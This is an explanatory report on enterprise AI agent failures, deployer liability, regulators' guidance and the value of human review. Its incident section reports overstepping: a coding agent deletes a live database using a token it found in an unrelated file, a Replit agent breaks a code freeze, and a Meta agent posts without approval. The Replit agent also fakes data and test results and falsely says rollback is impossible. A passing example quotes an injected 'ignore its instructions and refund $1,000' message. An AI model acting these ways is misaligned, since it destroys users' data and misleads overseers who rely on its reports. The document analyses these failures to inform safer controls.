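# Documented enterprise failures of AI agents and the cost of mandated human review

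## What an AI agent does in a company and where a person checks it

An AI agent uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps and can act through software tools, for example to issue a refund or change a database. Companies use agents to answer customers, change software, process invoices and draft reports. When an agent makes a mistake, the deployer (the organisation using the system, as distinct from its builder) may have to answer for the result to a tribunal, a regulator or an auditor. The usual safeguard, which some laws require, is human review, in which a person checks the agent's proposed action or finished work and can correct or stop it. Review takes paid time and delays the work, and reviewers miss some errors. A company deciding how much to review must therefore weigh the cost of checking against the cost of errors, usually with poor information about both.

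### Agents, chatbots and workflows

A chatbot only answers in conversation and changes nothing itself. Most current agents run on the same kind of model, a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on office computers, describes the loop that turns this text into actions. Software parses the model's output into actions, tools execute them, and the results go back to the model, whose next output may be another action. The tools are ordinary software functions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates data tools, which look things up, from action tools, which update a record or send a message.

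Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) found no consensus on what defines an agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, which would include most chatbots. OpenAI excludes simple chatbots. Its narrower definition better suits a discussion of failures, because a system without action tools cannot send money or delete a file.

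A workflow is a repeated business process made up of steps, such as handling refunds. A case is one complete run through it, such as one customer's request. Some technical writing, including the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), uses "workflow" to mean a fixed sequence of steps, in contrast to an agent. However, according to IMDA, most business deployments combine fixed rules with some freedom for the agent to choose its next step.

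### One refund, from request to record

Refunds are a convenient example because agents already handle them. *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an agent that greets a caller by name, looks up the order and processes a refund. AWS added more agents for this work a year later, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

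Suppose a customer of an online clothing shop orders a coat for £120 and boots for £80 on 25 November. On 5 January the customer sends back the coat and asks for a refund. The shop normally accepts returns for 30 days, but it has extended the period to 31 January for orders placed in November and December. The shop should therefore refund £120.

The agent first reads the message and looks up the order. It may misread the request as covering both items. A dishonest customer can also interfere at this stage. OpenAI gives the example of a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Nothing outside the agent has changed yet, so a misreading does no harm if a person or a later check catches it.

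Next the agent looks up the returns policy, where it may find the 30-day rule but miss the extension. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, gives almost the same example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Anyone who notices at this point can still correct the mistake at no cost, but the later steps build on it. IMDA describes the same effect in a supply chain, where an agent invents a stock figure that causes later orders to be too large or too small.

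Then the agent calls the payment tool with an order number and an amount. It can choose the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong input, such as £200 for the whole order. If the payment system responds late, the agent may try again and pay twice. Retrying a lookup is sensible, but retrying a payment is dangerous unless the payment system rejects duplicates. IMDA lists payments as irreversible, along with permanent deletion and sent messages. That is a little strict for refunds, since the shop can ask for its £80 back, but the customer may not return it. A wrongly refused refund is easier to fix because the shop can still pay it later.

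Last, the agent records the amount and the rule it applied, and sends the customer a confirmation. An employee can correct a faulty entry if the shop's software kept a log of what the agent did. Without a log, it may be impossible to work out the reason for the payment.

Reliability, the probability that a case is completed correctly under stated conditions, falls with every step that can go wrong. If each of the four steps is done correctly 98% of the time, and errors at one step are independent of errors at another, about 92 cases in 100 are completed correctly (0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92). Errors in real workflows are probably less independent than this. An agent that misses the extension once may miss it for every customer who relies on it, so errors can arrive in batches, which affects the choice of review.

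### Three places for a person

A person has the most power when they must approve an action before the agent takes it. The agent prepares the refund, and an employee accepts, changes or rejects it before any money moves, so the employee can still prevent the harm from any of the earlier mistakes. But the customer has to wait until someone gets to the request. If the shop handles 1,000 requests a day and each check takes two minutes, checking them all takes about 33 hours of work a day.

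A deployer can reduce this by holding only some payments for review. OpenAI recommends human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent has grown, and IMDA gives payments above a set amount as an example of a checkpoint. Suppose the shop sets the limit at £150 and one request in ten exceeds it. The review rate, the share of cases passed to a person, drops to 10%, and the work drops to a little over three hours. This rule would stop the mistaken £200 refund and let the correct £120 one through at once, but it would also let through every wrong refund below £150. The approver would also never see the customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal involves no payment.

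Whether an approver catches an error also depends on what the approval request shows. A line that reads "£200, within policy" doesn't show that the customer returned only the coat. IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short, which helps busy employees but may hide the detail that matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors, and that people stop paying close attention when they face a stream of approval prompts. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation, so it gives good reason to expect the problem in refund handling but doesn't show how large it is there.

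Review of finished work takes place after the agent has acted, so it does not delay the customer, but it also cannot prevent the payment under review. It can lead to a correction, such as a late refund to someone the agent refused, and can prevent the same error in later cases. For refunds, the CMA recommends that someone with appropriate experience regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers and check its decisions, including time limits and amounts.

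Such a review is more likely to catch common errors than rare ones. If an employee reads a random sample of 100 cases every second Friday, the sample has about an 87% chance of including an error that affects 2% of cases, but only about a 10% chance of including one that affects 1 case in 1,000. Even a common error can continue for two weeks before anyone looks. Review is much more effective when the finished work is a draft, such as an unsent report, because the reviewer can still prevent everything that would follow from it.

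Monitoring with power to stop means that a person watches the workflow while it runs and can halt it. In the shop, an employee might track the number of refunds per hour and have a way to switch off the payment tool. This doesn't delay normal operation. If a faulty policy page causes the agent to pay every request, the count jumps and the employee can prevent further payments, though not those already made. A single overpayment of £80 would not show up in the count. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for anyone to detect and prevent unauthorised actions before they do harm, and it recommends automatic alerts, for example after repeated failed tool calls.

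Companies can combine these forms of review, depending on which actions they could undo. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight. The agent completes about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample of them in biweekly audits. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. People handle the remaining 10%, including security changes, entirely themselves. This division would suit a refund agent less well, because small payments are as routine as password resets but harder to reverse.

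Any of these arrangements needs escalation, a way to pass a step or a whole case from the agent to a person. OpenAI suggests escalating after repeated failure (the agent still cannot tell what the customer wants after several attempts) or when an action is high-risk. The customer can also trigger escalation. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default when no employee is available to approve it, which protects the shop's money but makes the customer wait longer.

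### Wrong statements, wrong actions and missing records

The errors in the refund case differ in who is likely to discover them. A wrong statement is false or misleading text, such as the agent telling the customer that the return period ended on 25 December. The customer sees it at once but may believe it, and a regulator may learn of it through complaints. Under the CMA's guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another firm supplied the agent. Breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The deployer's regulatory exposure is the risk of such a fine, or of an investigation, order or claim.

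A wrong action changes something outside the conversation, such as the balance of a bank account. Whether anyone notices depends on who loses money. A customer who is £120 short will probably complain, but one who has received £80 too much may say nothing, and the shop will then find the error only if somebody compares refunds with returned goods. Digital Today relayed an account by an IBM executive, Suja Viswesan, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Because the account is second-hand, it is evidence that this can happen, but little more. Wrongly refusing a refund combines both kinds of error, since the customer receives a false statement and the shop fails to pay what it owes.

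An AI agent can issue a correct refund without recording the reason for it. The customer has no reason to complain, but an auditor who asks why the money left the account finds no support for the entry. Audit exposure is the risk that an auditor will find records wrong, unsupported or produced without adequate controls. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, the body that oversees US securities brokers, lists among the risks of agents that complicated multi-step tasks can make outcomes hard to trace. FINRA has urged firms to log prompts and outputs, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*, so a regulator may want the same log as the auditor. The law firm Snell & Wilmer warns in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* that an agent's automatic response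 to a security threat may itself create recordkeeping exposure if the company using the agent does not log and supervise that response.

The agent's own summary is a weak substitute for a log. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can misreport what they did, and they propose audits that compare the summary with the raw record of actions. In the shop, an auditor would take the amount from the payment system, not from the agent's note. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent may take a different sequence of actions each time it performs the same task, so an auditor who has followed one case cannot assume that the next went the same way.

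### What chatbot cases can show

Discussions of agent failures often include chatbots. Rabanser and colleagues open with a coding assistant that deleted a database, an agent that made an unauthorised purchase and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice, and they call all three agents. The chatbot cases are worth including because the legal question of who is responsible for a false statement to a customer is much the same whether or not the system could also have made a payment. The CMA's guidance covers both kinds of system. The best-known ruling, in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's misleading advice, is directly relevant to the message that the refund agent sends.

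Cases about wrong chatbot advice are a poor guide to wrong actions by agents. A chatbot's advice does damage only after a customer relies on it, but an agent with a payment tool can cause a loss directly. Chatbot errors are also easier to find. The Hitachi Research Institute observes that the misinformation in the Air Canada case was in plain text, whereas a wrong amount or a missing log entry may be invisible to anyone outside the company. Overpayments will seldom reach tribunals, because tribunals hear from people who believe they have lost something.

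### Kinds of evidence

A court ruling is strong evidence about responsibility because a tribunal has heard the dispute and made findings, but it covers one case and gives no error rate. Press and company reports establish that a failure can happen, but their details often come from only one party, and nobody knows how many similar failures went unreported. Surveys, including one of 86 deployed systems, are useful for learning what companies do and what they believe it costs. However, respondents chose to reply, and a vendor that runs a survey may also sell a remedy for the problems it reports.

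Controlled tests can produce an error rate because the researchers know the right answer to each task and can run it many times. Their weakness is that they do not fully match a company's real customers, policies and software. A company's own log of past cases comes closest to those conditions, but it can be used to measure errors only where someone has established whether the outcome was right.

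## Court rulings and regulators' statements on errors by automated systems

The two best-known rulings on AI errors, one from Canada and one from Germany, concern false statements. In each case, the company argued that it should not be held responsible for its system's text, and lost. UK regulators have since written that companies are also responsible for the actions their AI agents take, but no UK regulator appears to have fined a company for an agent's mistake.

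### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. A chatbot on the site replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for the difference, but Air Canada refused. According to Business Law Today, the airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but it still did not pay. Moffatt claimed C$880 before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

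The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who relies on it. The law firm Lerners lists five things Moffatt had to show. First, Air Canada had to owe Moffatt a duty of care, which it did because Moffatt was its customer. Second, the statement had to be untrue or misleading, and the airline's own bereavement page showed that it was. Third, the airline had to be negligent, and the tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Fourth, Moffatt had to have relied on the advice, and the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. Fifth, Moffatt had to have suffered a loss, which was the difference between the fares.

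Air Canada made two arguments that other companies might also be tempted to make. The first was that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its website. The tribunal answered that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is more trustworthy than another, or to check one against the other. The second was that the airline could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, picks out this passage as one of the two most important. The tribunal considered the chatbot simply part of the website. Air Canada may not have meant to claim that the chatbot was a separate entity, since it did not explain its argument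 and this was the tribunal's interpretation.

The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

Moffatt v. Air Canada has become a standard reference in discussions of AI, but it establishes very little about the technology. The chatbot gave the false answer in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it probably did not run on a large language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A model could have made up the answer, or an employee could have written an out-of-date script, and the result would have been the same. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools. Later courts may use it that way, but nobody showed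 that this chatbot was anything other than a pre-programmed tool.

The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada also has limited legal weight, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow law scholars that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Still, higher courts seem likely to accept its basic point that a company is responsible for its own website, because it would be odd if the company could avoid that responsibility by automating part of the site.

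The tribunal did not have to decide what would have counted as reasonable care, because Air Canada offered no evidence that it had regularly tested the chatbot against its fare rules or had employees read a sample of conversations. Either practice might have given it a defence even though this error got through. Companies that deploy such systems therefore have a reason to keep records of testing and human review. These records may not help against some other legal claims, such as breach of contract, which generally do not depend on whether the company was careful.

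### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. For some searches, the summaries had linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court found the system had confused the publishers with other, disreputable companies. After a hearing in April, the court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat the claims (PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*).

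Until then, German law had largely protected Google from direct liability for the content of its search results, on the reasoning that a search engine only points to other people's pages. The court gave three reasons for not extending this protection to AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. First, the overviews are in Google's own words; second, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources; and third, treating them like search results would leave victims of machine-generated falsehoods without a legal remedy, since there would be no other author to sue.

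Google argued that users can check the sources for themselves. The court rejected this defence, but Google repeated it after the ruling, saying that "people can dig deeper and verify," according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google added that the overviews sometimes miss context, as ordinary search results do. Air Canada made a similar argument about its bereavement page, but the defence is weaker here. Moffatt could have followed the link himself, whereas the publishers were not the ones reading the overviews. When an overview calls a company a fraud, the sources help that company only if readers actually check them.

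An injunction of this kind may be a bigger problem for a company than an award of C$650.88, because the court can fine it up to €250,000 for each violation. Complying is also harder than deleting a false sentence from a web page, since a generative system may repeat the claim in different words. The company has to filter or test the system's output to be confident that it complies.

The ruling is provisional, and Google is set to appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary and the court's theory of liability unusual, which suggests that the appeal will focus on that theory. Even if the ruling stands, it does not settle how to divide responsibility between a company that builds a system and one that only uses it, which matters to most deployers. The court did not need to decide this because Google both built the system and offered it to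 the public.

### Penalties for software that acted

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published court ruling or regulatory penalty against a deployer for a mistaken action by its AI agent, such as a wrong payment. This may be partly because disputes take time to decide. Moffatt's simple dispute took 15 months from the chat to the decision.

Penalties over older automated systems suggest what a regulator might look for. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the trading firm Knight Capital $12 million for inadequate controls. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that no second technician had checked the installation and that employees did not act on 97 automated emails,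 sent before trading opened, that pointed to the fault. Knight's software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but an agent with a payment tool can likewise repeat one mistake faster than anyone reacts.

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition from outside vendors to alert employees to suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers. The commission alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy or train its employees properly, and the settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Employees received the alerts and decided how to act on them, but this did not protect Rite Aid, since employees who cannot tell false alerts from true ones catch few errors.

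In both cases the regulator acted against the company that used the system, and based its case more on missing precautions than on the error itself. A regulator investigating an agent would probably ask similar questions about testing, permissions and review. The SEC's order against Presto Automation, which sold AI for taking drive-through orders, however, gives no guidance on liability for mistakes in customers' orders, because it concerned what the company had told investors about its product.

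### Guidance and enforcement in the UK

UK regulators have issued more statements about AI agents than enforcement actions. In January 2026 the data protection regulator, the ICO, wrote that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". On 8 October its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". His warning accompanied enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, after reports that agents in tests had bypassed protections and reached external systems. Nobody had been found in breach (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The ICO also asked for evidence by 20 November on how organisations control agents, which it plans to use for guidance and a statutory code.

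Three weeks later, on 30 October, the ICO issued a statement with the consumer regulator (the CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator, Ofcom, through their joint body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act on behalf of individual consumers. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market. Other companies will have to deal with these agents too, so in the refund example, the customer's own agent might ask the shop for the money.

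The first large test came on 24 November, when Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) wrote that suppliers must explain an agent's risks and limits and let consumers easily control how much it does alone. It added that the terms should hold no surprises about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong". Meta had already changed its terms after several weeks of talks with the regulator, which suggests that guidance can change a large company's conduct without a fine, at least when the regulator is monitoring it closely. The CMA announced no enforcement action, but said it would keep watching how Muse works in practice.

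The FCA published its expectations for financial firms on the same day. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as the banks and other firms it already regulates. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the system or bought it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's agent, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

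The FCA warns technology companies that they may need its authorisation if their agents move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, even if they call themselves technology providers. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, adds that some products may come to need authorisation after launch. The FCA also expects AI providers to back up their disclaimers with operational safeguards, which suggests that a warning to check the answer is not enough.

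These publications are all guidance. The law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the CMA's guidance for businesses is not legally binding. A court could read the law differently. The consumer law behind the guidance is binding, however. Businesses that break it can be fined up to 10% of turnover, and the CMA warns that they may also have to compensate the consumers they have harmed. The publications are therefore a good indication of what a regulator would argue in a future case, but they do not show how often regulators act or how large a penalty for an agent's mistake would be.

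### Who bears the loss

A customer who loses money through an agent's mistake will usually claim against the deployer, because that is the company the customer dealt with. The deployer may then try to recover some of the money from the agent's vendor under their contract, or from an insurer, but it bears any loss it cannot recover.

Suppose the online shop's agent pays 1,000 refunds twice, at an average of £100 each. Customers return 60% of the extra money when asked, which leaves £40,000 missing, and the employees who chase it cost another £10,000. The shop blames the vendor, but software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over some period. If the cap is the past year's fees and the shop paid £20,000, it can recover at most that much. It must also prove that the vendor broke the contract. If the cause was that the shop's payment system failed to reject duplicates,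 the vendor may owe nothing. The shop therefore loses between £30,000 and £50,000, before any insurance.

Often one company trains the model, another builds it into a customer-service product, and the shop connects that product to its payment system. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), the DRCF, a group of UK regulators, calls the resulting confusion the "many hands" problem. According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, responsibility becomes harder to identify when agents interact and one error leads to others. Ashurst advises companies to map their suppliers and agree in contracts beforehand who is responsible for what. This is sensible, but a small shop buying a standard product may have little power to change the vendor's terms.

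Insurance may not cover losses from these errors. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, made available new wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses carry. One form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to separate policies for products and completed work. The forms are optional, so their release doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

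The effect of the exclusions depends on the kind of error. If a shop's chatbot falsely called a competitor a fraud, much as AI Overviews did to the Munich publishers, a general liability policy might have paid for the claim, and the exclusion would remove that protection. The exclusions would make almost no difference to a case like Moffatt's or to the shop's duplicate refunds, because general liability policies do not normally cover purely financial losses. The standard US policy also does not count electronic data as tangible property, so it would usually not cover a deleted database. For most mistakes that an agent can make with a payment tool or a database, the relevant policies are those for professional errors, cyber incidents and crime. Their wording varies between insurers, so a deployer should ask whether they cover a payment its own software made by mistake.

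### Deployer liability or shared liability

One reason to hold the deployer liable is that few customers would bother to claim £120 if they first had to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the product or the shop's settings. Moffatt could not have known which company supplied the chatbot, let alone what its contract with Air Canada said. The deployer also makes many of the decisions that determine how much harm an error can do. It writes the returns policy, sets the payment limit and chooses the review rate. It also keeps the savings from using an agent in place of employees, so it seems fair that it should pay for the agent's mistakes.

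A deployer, however, cannot inspect or retrain the model. If a vendor's update causes its agents to ignore extended return periods at 500 shops, the vendor can correct the fault once, but each shop would have to discover it separately. The CMA writes, in relation to consumers, that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works. Much the same is true of a small business that buys one. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* similarly concludes from the ICO's January report that suppliers may have to build in controls, because end users often cannot govern these systems themselves. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

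Vendors can reasonably reply that they do not know every customer's policies and cannot stop a shop from giving an agent unlimited access to its bank account. A vendor that had to pay for every loss would charge more or forbid the riskier uses, and careful deployers would help pay for losses that careless ones caused.

The division of liability also affects how much review is worth paying for. Suppose that 2% of refunds are too large by an average of £80, an expected loss of £1.60 per refund. A check that costs £1 and catches three-quarters of these errors saves £1.20, so a shop that bears the whole loss should pay for it. If the vendor reimburses half of every loss, the check saves the shop only 60p and the shop has reason to stop checking, even though the check still saves the two companies together more than it costs. But if the shop bears the whole loss, the vendor loses money from errors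 only when its customers leave, and has less reason to reduce the error rate.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the customer's claim and the later division of the loss are separate questions. It makes sense for the customer to recover from the deployer in every case, and for the deployer to recover from the vendor when the vendor's product caused the error. A shop that gave its agent the wrong return period should bear the loss itself. If the agent had the right policy but did not apply it, the shop has a good argument that the vendor should pay. To make that argument, the shop needs a log of what the agent read and did, and a contract that requires the vendor to pay more than a token sum.

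## Incident reports of agents that deleted data or disrupted services

Most of what is publicly known about AI agents' mistakes comes from the people affected, the companies that supplied the software, and the press. The best-documented cases involve coding agents, which write and edit software and can run commands on a computer. Coding agents deleted live databases on the Replit platform in 2025 and at PocketOS in 2026. The owners got their data back in both cases.

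### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with the hosting company Railway and used the coding tool Cursor, which ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* roughly 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still did not know whether it could recover the data.

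On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It found login details that did not match and, without being asked to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. To get access, it searched for a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, without knowing that it also allowed deletions.

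The agent then sent Railway a single command, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database and, according to Crane, the backups, so both disappeared within nine seconds.

Crane discovered the deletion almost at once and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

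Railway later recovered the whole database. Abdelwahab gives the hosting company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps copies at another site in case a data centre fails, even for customers who have not set up backups. The agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. PocketOS therefore seems to have lost more than a day of normal business but no data permanently.

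Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a workspace or a project. Abdelwahab concedes, however, that Railway's website did not make it obvious which to choose. Each account also serves its writer's interests. Crane had angry customers and blamed two suppliers, while Railway used its post to recommend its own tools for agents.

Much of the publicity concerned the agent's "confession". When Crane asked it for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a leading question. One rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but the agent had not used git for the deletion.

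Crane contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit or regulatory action appears to have become public. The rental firms would probably have claimed against PocketOS, the company they paid, and the recovery reduced what they could claim.

### Replit

Replit is a service that uses an agent to write apps and then runs them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build a web app around a database of business contacts. He had worked with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

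Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent also had a written instruction to show every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025). It deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still change live data.

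The agent acknowledged the deletion when Lemkin questioned it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, dates the deletion to 18 July, the day Lemkin posted about it. If that date is right, Lemkin noticed within hours, but the date may have been taken from the post.

According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had also produced fake data and test results, and after the deletion it told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that covered the database. The blogger Vanlightly says Lemkin eventually tried it against the agent's advice and got the data back, but Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery.

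No lawsuit or regulatory action appears to have followed either. The incident was less serious than the one at PocketOS because Lemkin was experimenting and no other business is known to have stopped work. But it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of the damage when deciding how to repair it.

### Disputed incidents at Meta and Amazon

In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw Meta's incident report. Another employee followed its incorrect advice. *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* (Landymore) reports that for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to view, and that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

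Meta confirmed the incident, but a spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and should have checked it. The company also said nobody had misused user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. Meta is right that a person, not the agent, opened up the data, and headlines about a "rogue" agent obscure this. However, the agent did act without authorisation when it posted its answer. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty.

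Amazon disputed almost all of a press report about an incident in December 2025. The incident became public in early 2026, when the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system used by AWS customers. According to a summary of the report in The Standard, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

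Amazon replied that user error, not AI, was the cause, because access controls had been misconfigured. It said that only one service had stopped, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon described the AI tool's involvement as a coincidence. It has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation because, as GeekWire notes, it sells such tools to its customers.

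The accounts differ mainly about blame, since Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change. The agent chose to delete, and its permissions determined how much it could delete, so both contributed. Neither account shows whether an engineer working by hand would have made the same choice.

### Which controls would have helped

A company can try to prevent such incidents by using a more accurate agent, limiting what the agent can access, or requiring a person's approval. Separate backups can make a deletion much less harmful, though they do not prevent it. The table applies these controls to the four cases.

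| Incident | More accurate agent | Narrower permissions | Separate backups | A person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it if the token could only manage web addresses | Eventually restored the data | Would have helped if the request identified the live database |
| Replit | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it if the freeze had removed access | Rollback restored the data | Lemkin asked for it, but nothing enforced it |
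| Meta | Would have prevented it | Could have stopped the post, but not someone relaying the advice | No use against exposure | A person made the change and missed the error |
| Amazon | Would probably have prevented it | Would have prevented it, by Amazon's account | Might have shortened the interruption | Would probably have helped |

A deployer cannot count on a more accurate agent to prevent these incidents. Crane stressed that PocketOS had paid for the most capable model it could buy. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that three months later, a developer lost a database when the newer Claude Opus 5 confused the live system with the test system, and that backups restored only part of the data. Models have improved since then and probably make this mistake less often. But suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands a day and wrongly deletes something important once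 in every 100,000 commands. The company would still suffer such a deletion every 100 days on average. Halving the error rate would only extend the average interval to 200 days.

Limiting permissions works even when the agent makes a mistake, provided that the limits match the task. Matching them may have been harder at PocketOS than Railway's account suggests. The project tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict where they work, down to a single environment. But a token for managing the web addresses of live services needs access to the live environment, so it might still be able to delete that environment's storage. Crane wanted tokens that also restrict the type of operation. PocketOS could instead have kept the token somewhere the agent could not read it.

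Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours, during which customers could undo them, but the route the agent used had no such delay. Railway's main response was to extend the delay to that route. This seems an excellent control for deletions because it costs very little and nobody has to review anything before the agent continues. It would have let PocketOS undo the deletion within minutes.

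Delays and backups, however, protect against only some kinds of damage. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer who had accidentally deleted data inside a database asked for the same kind of rescue. Railway replied that this was a very different situation because its safeguards had covered the deletion of a whole volume. A backup also cannot undo an exposure like Meta's, because people have already seen the data.

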